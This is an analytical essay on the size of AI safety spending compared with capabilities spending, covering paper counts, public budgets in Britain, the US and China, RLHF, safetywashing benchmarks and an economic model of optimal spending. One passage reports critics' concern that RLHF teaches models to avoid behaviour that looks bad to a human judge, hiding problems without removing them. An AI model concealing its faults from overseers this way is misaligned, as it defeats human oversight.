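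In this count, safety means making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real-world use. That includes alignment, but also work on biased credit scores, explainable decisions and robustness to corrupted data. The count leaves out most work on public policy, even when it concerns AI safety. As a measure of work on catastrophic risk, it therefore includes much that is irrelevant and omits some work that matters.

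ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles by this definition from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. In a 2026 update covering 2019 to 2024, ETO counted 11,829 safety articles from the United States, 21% of the world's total, and 261,681 American articles on AI of all kinds, 14% of the total. These figures imply about 56,000 safety articles out of about 1.9 million AI articles worldwide, or about 3%.

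The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks, because ETO improved its database in the meantime and both figures are rounded. The gap between the United States and China is clearer. Safety made up 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones, although the database leaves out articles published only in Chinese. In both countries, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole.

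Large companies publish relatively more on safety. Dividing ETO's safety counts by its counts of all AI articles gives 9% for IBM, 8% for Amazon and 7% for both Microsoft and Meta, compared with 5% for Tencent and 3% for Alibaba. These percentages probably overstate safety's share of each company's AI research, because a company has commercial reasons to hide a better training method and reputational reasons to publish a paper on fairness.

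The balance has changed much more at the leading conferences. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify by topic all 55,794 papers that three of these conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. Fairness, truthfulness and general explainability were separate categories from AI safety, so this definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
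|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The old figure of 2% was about right for these conferences in 2023, but safety's share in 2026 is about four times that. Some of the growth could come from labelling, since authors now have more reason to present a paper as safety research. The total also includes 457 papers on alignment training, some of which probably improved models' usefulness as much as their safety. Excluding all 457 would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%.

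Most of these authors are outside the specialist field. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. Counting specialist organisations therefore leaves out many people who write safety papers, and counting safety grants leaves out much of the money that supports their work.

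Paper counts are also a bad guide to where safety money goes. Redwood Research won a grant of more than $70 million in the field of control, which accounts for nine conference papers in eight years, compared with 657 on interpretability. Researchers in newer areas often publish reports and blog posts instead of submitting to conferences.

The same problem affects the evidence that safety's share of Anthropic's publications has fallen. The count covered 86 posts on Anthropic's main research page, classified by title. It did not include a separate alignment blog, where a reader quickly found more than a dozen other safety posts. The apparent decline may therefore show only that Anthropic moved its safety posts to another page.

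### Why these ratios are smaller than ratios of money

The ratios based on counts of people or papers are far below the largest spending ratio, except for the 300 to 1 ratio, which compares almost everyone in machine learning with a few specialists.

| What is counted | Ratio of other activity to safety |
|---|---|
| Planned data-centre investment and expected safety grants, 2026 | about 400 to 1 |
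| AI articles, 2019–2024, broad definition of safety | about 32 to 1 |
| Employees of four labs, March 2026 | at least 28 to 1 |
| Papers at leading conferences, 2026 | 11 to 1 |

Compute explains much of the difference between staff ratios and spending ratios. Suppose a lab has 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, a ratio of 9 to 1, and each costs $0.6 million a year in pay and overheads. If each capabilities researcher also uses $5 million of compute a year and each safety researcher uses $1 million, the lab spends $504 million on capabilities and $16 million on safety, a ratio of about 32 to 1.

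The data-centre figure also includes chips used to answer customers' questions, which add no researchers or papers. Each paper counts once, whatever it cost. A frontier lab can spend billions of dollars on experiments and never present most of the results at a conference, while a university group can publish three papers on the inner workings of a small open model for a tiny fraction of that.

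## Government money in Britain, the United States and China

Governments also fund safety research, and counts of grants leave out nearly all of that money. Britain runs a well-funded institute and publishes its budget. The American government spends much less and leaves most of the work to philanthropists and AI companies. In China the state funds most of the research, but nobody has published how much it spends.

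### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release and looks for ways to make them safer. Its budget is £66 million per financial year (about $88 million, at $1.33 to the pound), and it has more than 100 technical staff. It also gets priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which its budget doesn't include.

In the 2025 Spending Review, ministers gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years from 2026 and investment budgets for four, so the institute gets between £60 million and £80 million a year on average, which is consistent with the £66 million.

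In the October 2026 Budget, the government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the announcement came two days after companies and governments took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Press accounts don't give the period the £120 million covers, but if it were spread over three years, the institute's yearly budget would rise to about £106 million.

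The £120 million is part of an AI security package that techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts at more than £415 million. The rest goes to biosecurity (£165 million) and two cybersecurity projects (£130 million). A broad definition of safety spending could include the biosecurity money. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) mentions a further £40 million for a unit that will investigate rogue AI agents, and there is a stronger case for counting that money.

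The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

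This mixture makes the project hard to count, because the companies' gifts aren't public money and two of the backers already appear in Manifund's table of private funders. The £27 million also can't be treated as a yearly amount. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

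Private funders can now match the institute's resources. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, nearly twice the institute's annual budget. Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute's website listed as chief scientist earlier in 2026, now leads Resolution.

Britain's other notable programme is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research. The programme's original aim was to find ways of giving mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, much as engineers can for a bridge or an aircraft. ARIA set aside £59 million for it, or about £15 million a year if spent evenly over four years. That is about 7% of the £220 million capital budget that DSIT (2026), the British science and technology department, lists for ARIA's work in all fields in 2026–27.

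Britain's total government spending on AI is harder to determine. Stanford HAI counts $454.4 million in British public AI contracts for 2024, about five times the institute's budget. But that figure excludes grants and counts some contracts at their maximum value instead of what the government paid.

The government's own plans give a better comparison. The institute's £240 million came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which leaves about £7 for other AI work for every £1 the institute gets. UKRI, the main public funder of British research, has committed another £1.6 billion to AI over four years, which raises the ratio to 14 to 1. A £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which a minister described in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, would raise it to about 19 to 1, although these sums may partly overlap. Even 19 to 1 is far below the ratios in the private sector,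 partly because the British government doesn't build frontier models.

### The United States

The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. That is about a ninth of the British institute's present budget, although nearly all of the leading labs are in the United States. The draft bill by Trahan and Obernolte would have increased CAISI's funding.

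The National Science Foundation also gave about $10 million in safety grants in 2024, by McAleese's count. Open Philanthropy helped fund the grant programme, so some of that money was private.

In the same year, the federal government spent about $5.9 billion on AI, according to Stanford HAI. Grants to researchers made up $5.05 billion, and the rest was contracts and similar agreements, three-quarters of them from the Department of Defense. CAISI and the safety grants together come to $20 million, or $1 for every $292 of other federal AI spending.

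That ratio probably exaggerates the imbalance, because the health department awarded 42% of the grant money and medical research adds little to frontier capabilities. Without the health grants, the ratio falls to about 190 to 1.

The $20 million also leaves out safety research that the National Science Foundation supports through its ordinary programmes. The foundation gave about $1.9 billion in AI grants in 2024, but no one has gone through them to check how much went to safety. If safety's share matched its share of American AI articles, which is 4.5% on ETO's broad definition, the foundation would have spent about $86 million on safety. Federal AI spending would then be about 60 times federal safety spending.

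By any of these figures, the government's share is small. Coefficient Giving expects to commit 100 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as Congress allowed for CAISI in 2024. American AI safety therefore depends heavily on what a few donors and companies choose to support. This private funding also gives young researchers more freedom than a state system would, since they can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that interests neither the federal government nor a frontier lab.

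### Why independent groups in China have so little money

That last comparison comes from an October 2026 essay on Chinese AI safety by Nick Corvino in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Corvino rejects the idea that Chinese people simply worry less about AI. While living in Beijing, Corvino met many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but there were hardly any jobs. Corvino concludes that independent safety work in China has "basically no money."

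Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, with $2.2 trillion between them, and one or two of them could finance a whole field. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, though, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave most of the American total. A company that depends on the government's goodwill is presumably less likely than a retired founder to back an unusual cause.

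The law also steers donors towards familiar causes. Under the 2016 Charity Law, charities must register, publish their finances and accept government supervision. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but it didn't want charities to gain independent political influence. In 2023 it amended the law to require charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party, as EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes. Health and education together received 62% of donations that year.

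Foreign donors face a stricter law, also from 2016. A foreign non-profit must either register an office in China, supervised by the public-security authorities, or work through an approved Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, and about the same share from Chinese sources a few years later.

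Coefficient Giving therefore couldn't easily repeat in China what it has done in America and Britain. Corvino thinks the Chinese government would be unlikely to allow large foreign grants to local organisations even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk. This seems right, given how many governments now treat AI as a matter of national security.

### State bodies and university groups

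In China, the state provides most of the safety funding that philanthropists provide elsewhere, through institutions that also do other work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a large think tank under the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Lab has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI but also develops its own family of language models. Each institution has to divide its money between safety and other work, and none seems to publish the split.

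China's counterpart to the British institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has no separate budget either. It launched in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked for universities and state bodies, so the launch itself added little or nothing to safety spending. It may have mattered for diplomacy, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call it a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI.

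Universities do much of the research. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, identified 28 key groups working on the safety of frontier AI, 20 of them at universities. It counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Shanghai AI Lab helped write about a tenth of the papers.

Much of the money for university research in China probably comes from state grants. The National Natural Science Foundation of China gives out roughly $4.5 billion a year across all the sciences, according to Stanford SCCEI's *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding for Decades*. The brief describes a dataset of all 746,732 projects the foundation supported from 1986 to 2023. Someone could search such a dataset for AI safety projects and add up the grants, but the total would leave out grants made after 2023, which probably matter most.

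The Chinese state's support for making AI more capable is easier to see than its spending on safety. It includes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, which RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes, as well as subsidised computing and local laboratories. Without a figure for safety spending, there is no way to calculate a Chinese equivalent of the British or American ratio.

Chinese companies may do more of the work on reducing AI risk. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness, the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). ByteDance promised to invest more in the safety of AI agents but did not say how much.

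### Safety as a service

China also has a commercial market for safety, mainly because of regulation. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or a similar product to the public must first file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company needs a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Its model must also give acceptable answers to a long series of sensitive questions, many of them political.

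ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (2026) looks at who helps companies through this process. A writer posing as a student start-up contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site. They quoted between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing for a generative AI product. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and to refund the fee if the regulator rejected them. Some local governments reward companies that file successfully, and the reward can cover the fee.

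Larger firms sell more serious work. RealAI tests models against attacks and monitors them after release. It also publishes research on interpretability and loss of control. The internet company NetEase tests models from Z.ai for dangerous capabilities before release. These services look much like the work of Western evaluators, except that customers pay for them. RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has.

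BotSmart, another vendor, claims that the Chinese AI safety market passed ¥89 billion in 2024 and would pass ¥113 billion (about $15.5 billion) in 2025. ChinaTalk is sceptical, and the number of filings supports its doubts. Companies have made just over 6,000 filings. At the highest price on Taobao, these would have cost about ¥480 million in total across all years, or 0.5% of BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone. Testing and monitoring cost more than paperwork, but surely not enough to explain the difference. BotSmart's forecast is also inconsistent. It gives ¥242 billion for 2028 and annual growth of 22.3%, but growing from ¥89 billion to ¥242 billion in four years would take about 28% a year.

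Most of this market wouldn't count as safety spending under a strict definition. The regulator has concentrated on political and social content and shown little interest in whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That could change as companies release more agents. If the authorities punished companies for whatever their agents did, a list of blocked words would give little protection, so companies would have a reason to pay for proper testing.

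### What the missing money does to a ratio

Analysts who add up AI safety grants mostly search English-language lists from private funders. Manifund's total of $1.85 billion for 2026 includes no money from governments or Chinese funders. The table adds the missing money in steps and compares each total with the $740 billion that four American companies planned to invest in data centres that year.

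| Safety spending counted | Total, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's thirteen funders | $1.85 billion | 400 to 1 |
| Plus British and American public money | $2.03 billion | 364 to 1 |
| Plus $160 million from China, about as much as Britain | $2.19 billion | 338 to 1 |
| Plus $1 billion from China instead | $3.03 billion | 244 to 1 |

The British part is £121 million, made up of the institute's £66 million, £40 million from one year of the new Budget money, and £15 million for Safeguarded AI. The American part is the $20 million from 2024. The Alignment Project isn't included separately, because that would count some of the money twice. Both Chinese amounts are invented to see how much they would matter.

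Even the larger figure leaves the ratio well above 200 to 1. To halve the original ratio of 400 to 1, China would have to spend about $1.67 billion a year on safety. That is more than a third of what its main science foundation gives to all the sciences, or about $60 million for each of the 28 groups that Concordia AI identified. Chinese safety spending could be several times larger than anyone guesses and still be small compared with spending on data centres.

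A fair comparison would also include Chinese spending on capabilities. Suppose China spends $50 billion a year on AI data centres and $100 million on safety. Adding both to the second row of the table would raise the ratio slightly, from 364 to 371. Leaving China out may therefore distort the ratio less than adding only its safety spending.

Including public money makes more difference to the 2025 figures, because private grants were smaller that year. The British institute, Safeguarded AI and the two American sums come to about $128 million a year. Adding this to Manifund's 2025 total of $566 million increases it by nearly a quarter and lowers the ratio of private investment in American AI companies to safety spending from 505:1 to about 410:1.

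The definition of safety could affect the ratio far more than any missing government budget. Adding BotSmart's ¥113 billion to that 2025 total would cut the ratio to about 18 to 1, but much of that money would have gone on stopping chatbots from discussing Taiwan or Tiananmen Square.

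## Training from human feedback, which counts on both sides

Anyone who defines safety spending has to decide how to count work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. Researchers worried about misaligned AI did much of the early work on RLHF, which then helped turn language models into products.

### How the training works

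In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from the internet, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team trained GPT-3 to do this, producing models called InstructGPT.

The team first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to users' prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by scoring each answer. Finally, the main model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read the answers in this last step, so it can use far more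 answers than people could judge.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, link the scores to people's choices with this formula:

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If response A scores 3 and response B scores 1, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a person will prefer A. If people keep choosing B, training adjusts the scores until the predictions match their choices. The reward model learns what people choose, which may not be what is true or safe. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

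### From safety research to ChatGPT

The 2017 paper came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and one of its authors was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. It starts from a safety problem. It is hard to write a rule that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly, and a robot that follows a crude rule may do something nobody wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

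InstructGPT made the commercial value of training from human feedback clear. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model also took little compute. The two training steps that changed the main model took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, about 1.8% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues, an alignment team, concluded that more alignment work was a better investment than larger models, at least for OpenAI's customers.

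The safety gains were uneven. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But when asked to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3, and it usually followed harmful instructions. Much of what it had learned was to do what users asked, which also helps malicious users.

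In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. By January 2023, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

People disagree about how much of that success was due to RLHF. Christiano, the method's best-known developer, defends his work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). One commenter replied that ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion in extra investment in capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it easy for the public to try, when few people had noticed how good language models already were. On this view, a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later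 if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Christiano has an obvious interest in a low estimate, and the evidence is thin. OpenAI had trained one earlier model by imitation and its successor with RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference between them modest. But the two models may also have differed in their training data. Imitating good answers was the first step of the InstructGPT method, so the alignment team would still deserve some of the credit even if the gains came from imitation.

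### Two ways of booking the same work

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research compute: $4 million on work that everyone would call safety, $6 million on RLHF and $90 million on everything else. The lab can count RLHF as safety or as capabilities. The table shows both options, and what happens under each if the lab doubles its spending on RLHF and changes nothing else.

| | RLHF booked as safety | RLHF booked as capabilities |
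|---|---|---|
| Safety share at first | 10% | 4% |
| Ratio of capabilities to safety | 9 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Safety share after RLHF doubles | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Ratio after RLHF doubles | 5.6 to 1 | 25.5 to 1 |

The choice changes the safety share by a factor of 2.5 and determines whether the same decision by a lab looks like a growing commitment to safety or a slight retreat. A lab that wants to look careful has a strong incentive to choose the version that shows growth. Anthropic's 6% is more believable because Anthropic counts evenly balanced work as capabilities.

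Splitting the $6 million between risk reduction and capabilities would be fairer in principle. But when one training run makes a model both more honest and more helpful, no set share of its cost belongs to each, so the split would depend on the judgement of whoever does the accounting.

### Safetywashing

One way to avoid arguing about labels is to measure what the work improves. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title is their term for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

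The researchers calculated a single capabilities score for each model from 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, using the combination of results along which the models differed most. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results. They then ranked 26 chat models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

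| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
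| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For image classifiers, accuracy on a test of difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capabilities.

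MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most here because they measure roughly what RLHF trains for, people's preferences between answers. A lab can raise both scores by training a bigger model. RLHF is still useful: OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and size can't explain that preference. The correlation shows only that a rising score is poor evidence of safety work.

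If a problem shrinks as models grow, companies will probably solve much of it while pursuing profit, so safety funders would do more good by spending on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

### Newer tests of the benchmarks

The models in that study are now old, and work from 2026 makes the relationship between safety and capability less clear. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. If two tests of the same kind of safety disagree, a correlation between "safety"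 and capability depends heavily on which test the analyst picks.

It can also depend on the scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The official score had a 76% correlation with MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The correlation fell to 16% when the score counted only how often a model correctly recognised harmless records. Another flaw in the official score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models.

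Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Across seven models, recognising harmless records seemed to trade off strongly against refusing harmful tasks, but the trade-off disappeared with 18 models.

A model can improve on every test of good behaviour and still become more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might rate as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not design a weapon.

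### Can safety work raise the risk?

Critics of RLHF say it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. They also say it teaches a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to a human judge, which may hide a problem without removing it. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the hidden problems.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) go much further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, published in the journal Philosophical Studies. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only help her fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form and rests on four assumptions:

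1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four assumptions hold, safety measures do harm. This conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose that without safety measures AI would certainly fail early and kill 10,000 people, while a later failure would kill 10 million. Safety measures that reduced the chance of any failure to 1% would still lead to 100,000 expected deaths. They would have to reduce that chance below 0.1% to lower the expected death toll.

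Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider several ways out. One is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that safety depends on fallible people and that near-perfection is very hard to reach, just as hitting the centre of a bullseye is far harder than hitting the dartboard. Another is to accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, but the same obstacles apply, and damage such as deaths can't be undone. A third is that people learn from failures, but Cappelen and colleagues answer that the argument applies again to the next climb.

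The weakest point is the focus on the first failure. An injured climber goes home, but if one company's AI caused a disaster, other companies could keep developing theirs. An early disaster would prevent a later one only if it made people stop or change course, which is not guaranteed. The philosophers give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but saving it is still plainly right. They doubt that AI is such a simple case, because an early disaster might prompt precautions against the next one.

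The argument also doesn't cover every kind of safety work. A reader replying to *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* on the forum LessWrong objects that many safety advocates mainly want to pause development, which is more like asking the climber to stop. A test that leads a lab to withhold a dangerous model is also more like asking the climber to stop, while RLHF is much more like giving the climber chalk. Cappelen and colleagues note that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and so advance faster. This part of the argument applies even if disaster isn't certain. It is a good reason to place somewhat less value on safety work that mainly makes AI easier to sell, but a poor reason to stop funding safety.

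### Capabilities work that lowers the risk

Spending on capabilities can also help safety. More capable systems make fewer careless mistakes, and safety researchers need strong models to study, as Anthropic argues. Christiano adds that holding back useful methods could leave a backlog of easy improvements, making progress slower now but more sudden later, when systems are more dangerous. This is plausible, but it assumes that smoother progress later is worth more than the time gained by going slower now.

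The most important version of this argument is that AI will soon do safety research. Resolution already plans to buy large amounts of model output for its work on alignment theory. If a better model lets a team of ten do the work of a hundred, the money spent training it has done more for safety than most grants.

But the same model also speeds up everyone else. According to Soni, Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. In the July sample, about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, so other research got about seven times as much. Automation will reduce risk only if safety gets a larger share of the agents' work, or if the agents are unusually good at safety research. The second is doubtful, because agents do best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and much safety research doesn't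 have such answers.

### Tests for telling them apart

The simplest way to classify a paper is by its title. *How much of ai labs research is safety* used a language model to estimate how likely each publication was to concern safety, then rounded the answer to yes or no, so a mixed project counts entirely on one side. A title such as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mentions neither safety nor alignment, so this method could easily miss a paper by an alignment team.

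Ren and colleagues want the creators of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities, and they want labs to claim progress on safety only when safety has improved more than capabilities. Researchers could check this by measuring both before and after applying a method to a model. Researchers have tried to make such comparisons the norm before, but later work in some areas returned to scores that rise with capabilities. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend designing benchmarks on which a model can't score higher just by being more capable.

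Christiano proposes judging research by whether there is a good argument that it addresses an important way for AI to fail. This test of purpose would keep some work that a correlation test throws out, but it is easier to abuse, since almost any project can come with such an argument. It also helps funders to ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway.

Whether RLHF counts as safety or capabilities spending depends partly on when the work was done. In 2017 it addressed a recognised safety problem, and few companies had a commercial reason to pay for it. By 2023 it was part of the most successful AI product in the world. An analyst could reasonably count the first experiments as safety spending and a lab's routine RLHF today as capabilities spending. Research on where the method fails, such as on tasks that human judges can't assess, could still count as safety.

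## Charles Jones's calculation of how much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much it would be worth paying to lower the risk. The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending can't answer this, because capabilities spending matters here only if it changes the risk. If data-centre investment doubled and the risk stayed the same, the ratio of that investment to safety spending would double, but the right amount to spend on safety wouldn't change.

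### The value of a life, and the Covid-19 comparison

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $86,000). If the danger would come within the next twenty years, it would be worth spending up to $5,000 per person each year to avoid it, or 5% to 6% of GDP.

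That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes. Jones's calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future people, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

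Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to check whether such sums are realistic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, mostly because people worked, travelled and shopped less. A 1% risk of extinction is about three times that mortality rate. *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) presented an earlier model, in which society should give up at most 28% of a year's consumption to avoid all the deaths if the mortality rate was 0.44%, and at most 41% if it was 0.81%.

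The comparison with the pandemic makes the numbers less surprising, but it is weak support for any particular figure. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Nor can anyone watch the risk from AI fall after a grant, as people could watch infections fall when they stayed at home.

### The model

In Jones's model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. A single danger hangs over everyone. At the end of a period of several years, humanity either dies out or survives. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

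u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is utility, the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β reduces it slightly because it lies in the future.

Spending one more dollar has a cost and a benefit. The person consumes a dollar less and loses u′(c), the utility of the last dollar. The probability of extinction falls by −δ′(x), which is worth that reduction times βV. If the benefit is larger, it makes sense to spend more, and if the cost is larger, less. At the best level of spending they are equal:

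u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by c × u′(c), and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives a more useful form:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (βV ÷ (u′(c) × c))

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by the person's yearly consumption, which is about 180 if the life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000. Jones uses deliberately low numbers for the other two, an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

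### A worked case

For a fuller answer, Jones has to say exactly how risk falls with spending. He uses this formula:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The first term is risk that spending cannot remove. The second shrinks as spending grows, but each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The table lists the assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main case | Range in the simulations |
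|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| T | Years of spending before the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| V ÷ u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |

The speed of the decline, α, equals −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 in the main case. Jones also assumes that u′(c) = 1 ÷ c², so a person who has given up a tenth of their income values an extra dollar about 23% more than before.

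The value of life needs two adjustments. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger comes, which cuts 180 to 135. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years cuts it again, to 122. With income set to 1, the condition for the best level of spending becomes:

1 ÷ (1 − x)² = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × e^(−6.93x)

The left side is the cost of spending slightly more and the right side is the benefit.

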